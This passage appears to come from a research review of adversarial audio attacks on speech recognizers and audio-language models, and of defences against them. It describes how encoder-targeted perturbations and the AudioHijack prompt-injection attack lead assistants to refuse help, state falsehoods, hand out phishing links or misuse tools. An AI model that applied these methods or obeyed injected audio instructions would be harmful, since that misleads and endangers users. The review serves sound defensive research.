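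They conclude that the weakness is fundamental and doesn't come from a lack of data. That holds for this kind of fine-tuning, but hours of audio are a poor measure of how far a model has moved from its base. The models went through the 1,000 hours only once, and the paper doesn't report how much their weights changed. Based on Chin and colleagues' results, whether attacks transfer should depend on that distance. A developer might increase it with a higher learning rate or more passes through the data, though this might reduce accuracy.

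The noise baseline is unusually convincing. The team mixed the Polish test recordings with babble (many people talking at once) at an SNR of 15 dB.

| Model fine-tuned on Polish | Clean | Babble at 15 dB | Attack at 27 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 12.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| MMS 1B | 8.9% | 15.6% | 84.0% |

The comparison puts the attack at a disadvantage, since noise at 15 dB has about 16 times the power of a perturbation at 27 dB. Sensitivity to noise therefore can't explain these results.

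Nafez and colleagues describe the effect of the perturbations as a steady hiss that may be faintly audible between words. On automatic measures, the attacked Polish recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility and 3.0 for sound quality, where the maximum is 4.5.

The study never applies a perturbation made on one base model to a recognizer fine-tuned from another, so it doesn't show how much of the damage depends on having the right base. The team had everything needed to test, for example, whether attacks made on Whisper medium work on the fine-tuned versions of Whisper large-v3-turbo. Tests by Wu and colleagues and by Olivier and Raj suggest that a mismatched base would greatly reduce the damage, because perturbations made on one pretrained encoder did much less damage to recognizers built on another.

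The study also leaves out targeted attacks. Nafez and colleagues argue that a recognizer guaranteed to resist every untargeted attack would resist targeted ones too. That is true, but no such guarantee exists here, and a perturbation that reliably ruins a transcript may be useless for producing a command. The closest evidence is still Olivier and Raj's test with two recognizers fine-tuned from the same Base model, where part of the target text transferred in both directions. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with Whisper or MMS.

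An attacker who can't control what the transcript says could still use such perturbations to keep speech out of keyword searches, content moderation or audit logs. Like other perturbations made for a single recording, they suit files prepared in advance better than live speech.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer computes perturbations that mislead the current version of the model, then trains it to transcribe the perturbed audio correctly. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria et al., 2022) applies this to a recognizer that has already learned to transcribe clean speech, because full adversarial training has trouble converging in speech recognition.

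The attacker knew everything about the model and the defence. Perturbations with a peak of 0.01, where full volume is 1, raised the undefended recognizer's WER to 64% after seven gradient steps and 98% after 500. Adversarial fine-tuning and a little random noise added to the input lowered these figures to 40% and 69%. The defence made almost no difference against perturbations ten times as large.

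Nafez and colleagues think this standard method is stricter than necessary for a model whose weights are private. In terms of the earlier formula, standard adversarial fine-tuning is designed to shrink the victim's response to the worst possible perturbation, a response of roughly ε Σ |g′ᵢ|. An attacker who has only the base model can't compute that perturbation, so the developer mainly needs to shrink ε Σ g′ᵢ · sign(gᵢ), the response to perturbations computed from the base model's gradient.

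Their defence, TransferBreaker, combines three ideas:

1. The developer computes perturbations on the frozen base model, as the attacker would, and trains the new model to transcribe the altered recordings correctly.
2. For about half of the training steps, the perturbation comes from a mixture of two gradients, one from the base model and one from the model in training. The mixture starts close to the base model's gradient and ends with equal weights. This prepares the model for attackers who have something closer to it than the base.
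3. The developer also penalises the model when its encoder represents an attacked recording differently from how the base model represents the clean one.

Written out, the training minimises

L(f(x + δ), y) × 4 + L(f(x), y) + 2.5 × D

where f is the model in training, y the correct transcript and D the average squared difference between the two representations. The perturbations used in training have an SNR of 22 dB, so they are about three times as powerful as those in the test.

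The third part seems to conflict with Chin and colleagues' finding that models closer to their base were easier to attack. One method they tested keeps a model's features close to the base model's, and attacks succeeded more often with it than with plain fine-tuning. But that method compares only clean images, so the model can still react to a perturbation just as its base does. TransferBreaker compares an attacked recording with a clean one, so it directly penalises that reaction.

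### What the defence gains and costs

Across all twelve combinations of model and language, TransferBreaker lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered it to 42.8%. Both methods were somewhat less accurate on clean speech than ordinary fine-tuning, which had an average WER of 16.4%, compared with 18.9% for TransferBreaker and 20.3% for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

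Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean WER by about eight points, from 24.5% for the base models. The defence raises it by 2.5 points, which undoes about 30% of that improvement. For wav2vec 2.0 in Polish it undoes 70%, because the WER fell from 18.8% to 12.2% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 16.8% with the defence.

Nafez and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Polish and Portuguese with three of the base models. The surrogate attack in the last column comes from an attacker who fine-tunes a defended model of their own. Averaging over the six combinations gives these WERs:

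| Training method | Clean speech | Attack made on the base | Surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13% | 91% | – |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Base perturbations only | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| Base perturbations and representation penalty | 15% | 21% | 56% |
| Base perturbations and mixed gradients | 16% | 27% | 44% |
| All three (TransferBreaker) | 16% | 24% | 43% |

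Training on the base model's perturbations provides most of the protection against attacks made on that model. The full method also mixes the gradients, which weakens this protection a little but helps considerably against attacks made on the surrogate. A developer worried only about attacks made on the base would do better without the mixed gradients.

The attacker and the developer compute perturbations on the same base model in nearly the same way, so the test closely matches the defence. To check whether the defence works only against that attack, Nafez and colleagues tried seven other gradient attacks, some designed to transfer better. The strongest raised the defended models' WER by at most about four points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular algorithm.

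Two easier alternatives did worse. Doubling the length of standard adversarial fine-tuning on Polish Whisper medium lowered the WER under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%. The second was to clean the audio before an ordinarily fine-tuned model transcribed it. A general noise remover left the WER under attack at 64%. A stronger purifier, which rebuilds the sound with a diffusion model, lowered it to 52% but raised the WER on unattacked audio to 23%.

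The defence also works with very little data. It cut the WER under attack from 96% to 26% with about 2.5 hours of Finnish, and from 94% to 35% with 2.3 hours of Vietnamese. Training takes longer, but the finished recognizer runs as fast as before. One pass through 30 hours of Polish took 5.2 hours for Whisper medium on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 2.9 hours for the standard method and 25 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

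The paper has no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much. The gaps between 93%, 43% and 28% are far too large for the missing error bars to matter, but a difference of one or two points, such as 45% versus 43% for surrogate attacks, may be due to chance.

### Attackers who copy the defence

The surrogate attack needs no access to the victim model or its data. The attacker downloads the base model, applies TransferBreaker to it with public recordings (audiobooks, in the experiment), and computes perturbations on the resulting surrogate. Against victims protected by TransferBreaker, the attack produced a WER of 37% to 49%. An attack that used six stages of the surrogate's training at once added about two percentage points on Polish.

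For the Polish models, Nafez and colleagues compared attackers who know different amounts about the victim:

| What the attacker has | Whisper medium | wav2vec 2.0 Large |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| A surrogate trained on other recordings | 44.1% | 40.7% |
| A surrogate trained on the victim's recordings | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| The victim itself | 57.5% | 54.5% |

The attack improves most when the attacker switches from the base model to the first surrogate. Having the victim's own training recordings adds only about 4.5 points, and the Portuguese results are almost the same. Keeping the training data secret therefore gives a developer little protection, since an attacker can get most of the improvement with public audio in the same language.

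Training a surrogate isn't much of an obstacle either. At the speed above, four passes for Whisper medium take about 21 hours on one graphics card, and the attacker can reuse the surrogate for any number of recordings. A determined attacker can therefore undo a good part of the protection. Still, the defended models under a surrogate attack make about half as many errors as ordinarily fine-tuned models do when the attacker has only the base model.

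### Perturbations outside the training

Adversarial fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore particular kinds of change, and an attacker can switch to another kind. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested this with Whisper small. Its attackers used the public model as the proxy, and the victims were four versions of Whisper small trained with different forms of adversarial training. These are the WERs on English audiobooks:

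| Attack made on public Whisper small | Public model | Four defended models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61% | 8–10% |
| VMI-FGSM | 79% | 30–39% |
| Sound that silences Whisper | 99.5% | about 6% |
| Altered speech features | 75% | 67–71% |

The defended models look almost immune to projected gradient descent, but VMI-FGSM causes three to four times as many errors. Both are gradient attacks that add noise to the waveform, but VMI-FGSM steadies each gradient by sampling nearby versions of the recording. Testing only with projected gradient descent would have made the defences look much better than they are.

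Adversarial training barely reduces the effect of the last attack, which alters the features of the speech and rebuilds the sound from them. The defended models learned to cope with noise added to a recording, but this attack doesn't work by adding noise. It also still worked in a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphone microphones, where the WER was 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech played the same way.

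That test did not include TransferBreaker, and Nafez and colleagues tested it only against attacks that add a perturbation to the waveform. Its penalty on changed representations might help against altered features, but it is trained on the same kind of added noise as the defences that failed.

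## Do attacks transfer between audio-language models that share an encoder?

Developers build public encoders into audio-language models, which combine sound with text and can answer questions about a recording, hold a spoken conversation or operate other software. If several products contain the same encoder, one perturbation could work on all of them, even if their language models are unrelated.

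There is little evidence on whether attacks transfer between audio-language models that share an encoder. One experiment on two models from the same developer found substantial targeted transfer, but it can't show that the shared encoder was the cause.

### From sound to answer

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, normally one for each token of text. An audio-language model adds vectors that represent sound. Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Voxtral*, describe how two models from the company Mistral AI do this:

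1. An encoder based on Whisper large-v3 turns a log-mel spectrogram into 50 vectors for each second of sound.
2. An adapter, which is a small network, merges every four vectors into one and converts the result into the format that the language model takes.
3. The language model processes these vectors together with the user's text and writes an answer.

The encoder has 640 million parameters in both Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small, while the language model has 3.6 billion in Mini and 22.9 billion in Small. The encoder makes up less than 3% of Voxtral Small, but all information about the sound has to pass through it.

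Write E for the encoder, and Aᵢ, Mᵢ and pᵢ for the adapter, language model and text instructions of product i. The product's answer to a recording x is

Mᵢ(Aᵢ(E(x)), pᵢ)

Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation δ for which E(x + δ) = E(xₜ), where xₜ is a recording of a spoken command. Every product that contains E then responds to x + δ as it would to the recorded command. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the adapters or the language models.

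In practice, the match has some error r. If the adapter is roughly linear, the language model in product i receives Aᵢ E(xₜ) + Aᵢ r. One adapter may shrink the error and another may amplify it, so an attack that works on one product could fail on another.

An attacker can also optimize the perturbation against one entire model, including its language model. Such a perturbation may exploit a quirk of that model's adapter or language model, in which case it may not transfer to another model with the same encoder.

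Some models round the encoder's output to the nearest entry in a fixed inventory of sound units. If two models shared both the encoder and the inventory, an attack would only have to produce the right units, and both models would receive exactly the same sequence. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks 13 audio-language models, of which three round the output this way, nine pass on unrounded vectors, and one does both.

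### Which models share an encoder?

*Whisper-AuT* (2026), which presents an adapted version of Whisper's encoder, describes Whisper as the typical choice for audio-language models. But "Whisper-based" models don't necessarily contain the same weights.

| Model | Audio encoder |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | The encoder from Qwen2-Audio |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AF-Whisper, an adapted Whisper |
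| OmniVinci | AF-Whisper, from Audio Flamingo 3 |
| Voxtral Mini and Small | Based on Whisper large-v3 |
| Granite-Speech | A separate Conformer with ten blocks |
| Qwen3-Omni | AuT, a new encoder |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | AuT, again trained from scratch |

An adapted encoder can itself be shared between models. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) describes AF-Whisper as a single encoder trained on varied kinds of audio. *OmniVinci* (2025) reports that AF-Whisper did better than Qwen2-Audio's encoder on both speech and other sounds, and uses it in its own model.

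When Mistral began training Voxtral, it froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the encoder stayed frozen after that. Of the two public models, Mini and Small, only Mini later had an extra round of training based on preferences between answers. Their encoders may be identical or may differ. Even if a developer retrains a public encoder, attacks may still transfer, as they did from public base models to the recognizers that Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned.

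According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team replaced Whisper with AuT, an encoder of about 650 million parameters that it trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next version from scratch on 40 million hours.

Qwen3-Omni's encoder, AuT, breaks the link to Whisper, but model reuse continues. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recognizer that the same team built on the pretrained Qwen3-Omni model. Qwen3-Omni's licence also lets others use its encoder, so AuT could become a shared public component too. It is unclear whether Qwen3-ASR and Qwen3-Omni contain the same encoder, because the Qwen3-ASR report describes the encoder training as identical but gives 40 million hours for it instead of 20 million.

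Much less is known about commercial products whose weights are private. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, argue that many deployed systems combine an open encoder with a private language model. They cite the reports on Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, whose weights are public. Their claim is a plausible guess about private products, but nobody outside the companies can say how many contain Whisper's encoder.

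### An attack on the encoder alone

Ziv and colleagues tested whether control of the encoder is enough to control what a language model writes. They first synthesized a spoken command and recorded the encoder's output for it. They then looked for one universal perturbation that brings the encoder's output for any recording close to that of the command. The loss is

(1/L) Σ [1 − cos(E(x + δ)ⱼ, E(xₜ)ⱼ)], summed over the L frames,

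where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Every frame has to match, so the perturbation must hide what the speaker said as well as add the command.

Each of three commands had its own perturbation, trained on LibriSpeech using Qwen2-Audio's encoder. Each perturbation was tested on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the command exactly, except that spellings such as "Quinn" were also accepted for "Hey Qwen".

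| Command | Phone-style speech | LibriSpeech | One-second keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 78% | 79% | 61% |
| "Unlock the door" | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Random noise with the same peak limit never produced a command. The attack needed half as much memory as an attack through the whole model. It also used no gradients from the language model, which matters for an attacker who has only the encoder.

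The perturbation's peak could reach 0.02 of full volume (34 dB below the maximum), the same limit that Raina and colleagues set for the sound that silences Whisper. Because speech averages well below its peak, the SNR would be only about 14 to 19 dB if the perturbation stayed near this limit and the speech peaked at full volume. It would be lower for quieter recordings. Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible and illustrate this with a spectrogram, which can't show whether listeners would notice it.

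The researchers use "transfer" to mean that the attack works on new speakers and collections of recordings. They tested only Qwen2-Audio, so the claim that the same sound would work on other products with its encoder is an untested argument. They measured whether the model transcribed the command, which doesn't show that a voice assistant would carry it out.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that the encoder alone determines whether an attack works. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, they trained silencing sounds like those that Raina and colleagues made for Whisper, but computed them through the whole audio-language model. A 0.64-second sound had been enough to silence Whisper medium, but sounds of that length silenced neither Qwen2-Audio nor Granite-Speech. A 3.2-second sound did silence Qwen2-Audio on practically every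 recording.

On Granite-Speech, the 3.2-second sound succeeded 98.5% of the time when the model always chose the most likely next token, but 46% of the time when it compared five candidate sentences at a time. The encoder, weights and sound were the same in both cases, so two products with the same encoder could differ at least as much. Ma and colleagues suggest that similar models may be vulnerable too, but they attacked each model separately and did not try one model's sound on the other.

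### SoundBreak and the missing baseline

Hussain and colleagues studied models that combine sound, video and text, and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They report that attacks on one encoder don't transfer to other architectures. Their most relevant attack repeats one ten-second perturbation through every recording and pushes the encoder's output away from its normal direction. The attack made 89% of previously correct answers wrong on VideoLLaMA2, the model they used to compute the perturbation.

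To test transfer, they measured the cosine similarity between each encoder's output for clean and attacked recordings. Lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Encoder tested | Made on VideoLLaMA2 | Made on Qwen2.5-Omni | Made on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANN (audio classifier) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

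The paper's text reports that the perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 left the similarity at 0.75 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.70 for Qwen3-Omni. Those numbers come from the first row. PANN served only as a test encoder and appears only as a row, so the rows must be the encoders tested. The first row must therefore show perturbations made on the two Qwen models and tested on VideoLLaMA2, which makes the correct figures for the VideoLLaMA2 perturbation 0.77 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.96 for Qwen3-Omni.

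On this reading, the perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 affects that model's encoder most, but the other two columns don't fit the conclusion that perturbations are specific to one encoder. The perturbation made on Qwen2.5-Omni changed PANN's output slightly more than the output of that model's own encoder, and the one made on Qwen3-Omni changed its own model's encoder output least of the four. The output of Qwen3-Omni's encoder barely changed under any of the perturbations, so the table may mostly show that some encoders' outputs change direction more easily than others.

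A noise baseline would help separate these explanations, but Hussain and colleagues don't include one. The omission matters because the perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 had about 1.5 times the power of the original sound, and random noise that loud would also change an encoder's output, possibly by different amounts in different encoders.

They tested transfer to the models' answers with another attack, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. The numbers are the percentages of previously correct answers that became wrong.

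| Attack made on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

The transfer test can't show much about transfer because it used a weak version of the attack, which turned at most 10% of correct answers wrong on VideoLLaMA2, the model it was trained on. With more training, the same method reached up to 93%. The test also had no noise baseline, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the perturbation's design.

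The Whisper results in the same study even suggest some transfer between unrelated encoders. Hussain and colleagues attribute Whisper's errors to the loudness of the perturbations, but their figures don't bear this out:

| Attack made on VideoLLaMA2 | Sound relative to perturbation | Rise in Whisper's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces attention to the video | −1.0 dB | 10 points |
| Changes the encoder's output | −1.8 dB | 96 points |
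| Combines all six attacks | −6.2 dB | 49 points |

The first two perturbations are almost equally loud, yet one causes nearly ten times as many additional errors as the other. The third is louder than the second but causes half as many additional errors. The design of the encoder attack therefore seems to matter on Whisper too, at least for causing transcription errors. AudioShield, which misled Qwen-Audio, also transferred without a shared encoder.

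### Do the two results conflict?

Neither study tests whether attacks transfer between models that share an encoder. Ziv and colleagues never transferred their attack to a second model, and Hussain and colleagues did not test two models with the same encoder. VideoLLaMA2 uses the BEATs encoder, while Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder comes from Whisper. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Omni's encoder, AuT, from scratch, so its weights do not come from Whisper, although the SoundBreak paper also calls it "Whisper-style."

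An identical encoder could explain why one attack worked so well and the other carried over so poorly. But the studies also differ in their goals, training and loudness. One attack is meant to reproduce the features of a real command, while the other is only meant to push features away from their normal values. To isolate the encoder's role, researchers would have to run the same attack on a second model with the same encoder and on a third with a different one.

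### From Voxtral Mini to Voxtral Small

Chen, Wang and colleagues carried out the first half of that comparison. Their attack, AudioHijack, alters a recording that a user later gives to an assistant, for example to summarise. It aims to make the assistant write a response the attacker has chosen, whatever the user asks. The attacker computes the perturbation through the whole model and trains it with many different requests, because they don't know which one the user will make.

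They made recordings on a local copy of Voxtral Mini and played them to the versions of Mini and Small that Mistral hosts for paying customers. They describe the two models as having the same audio encoder and different language models. These are the rates at which each hosted model showed the intended behaviour:

| Intended behaviour | Hosted Mini | Hosted Small |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that it can't hear the audio | 97% | 57% |
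| Refuses to help | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat | 55% | 37% |
| Gives the user a phishing link | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona, such as a pirate | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool, such as downloading a file | 65% | 41% |

On average, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on Mini and 45% of the time when transferred to Small, whose language model is six times as large. The phishing link transferred worst, probably because every character of a web address has to be right.

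The study has no noise baseline. This matters for the first two behaviours, since a model might refuse to help or say that it can't hear anything just because the recording sounds strange. The other four are hard to explain that way, since damaged audio wouldn't make an assistant announce that it will talk like a pirate. Three of those four have rates of 37% to 55%, which is good evidence of targeted transfer.

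The percentages probably overstate how well an average recording would transfer, because the team used only trials that had already succeeded on the local model, 50 for each behaviour. In their main experiments, they made one recording for each target response and tried it with many user requests. Most behaviours had only two target responses, so a set of 50 trials may come from as few as two recordings. A different pair could give quite different results.

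The attack was also less noticeable than most earlier attacks that transferred commands. It changes the recording in a way that resembles room echo, with an average SNR of about 29 dB. The team measured this against a copy of the recording with natural echo added, so the figure excludes the echo itself and isn't comparable with SNRs for ordinary added noise.

Chen, Wang and colleagues write that attacks don't yet transfer well between model families, but they don't report how often recordings made to attack Voxtral succeed on a model from another family, so there is no comparison with a different encoder. Mini and Small also share more than an encoder, since the same company trained both on speech in the same way and developed their language models. Any of these similarities could help an attack transfer, especially one computed through the language model.

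The encoders in Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small may not be identical, because the account of Voxtral's training has gaps. Mistral has published the weights of both models, so anyone can compare the encoders directly, although the hosted versions may differ from the published ones. If the encoders match, the attack by Ziv and colleagues would be a better test than AudioHijack of the risk from sharing an encoder. A perturbation trained only on Mini's encoder can't exploit Mini's language model, so success on Small would be much easier to attribute to the encoder.
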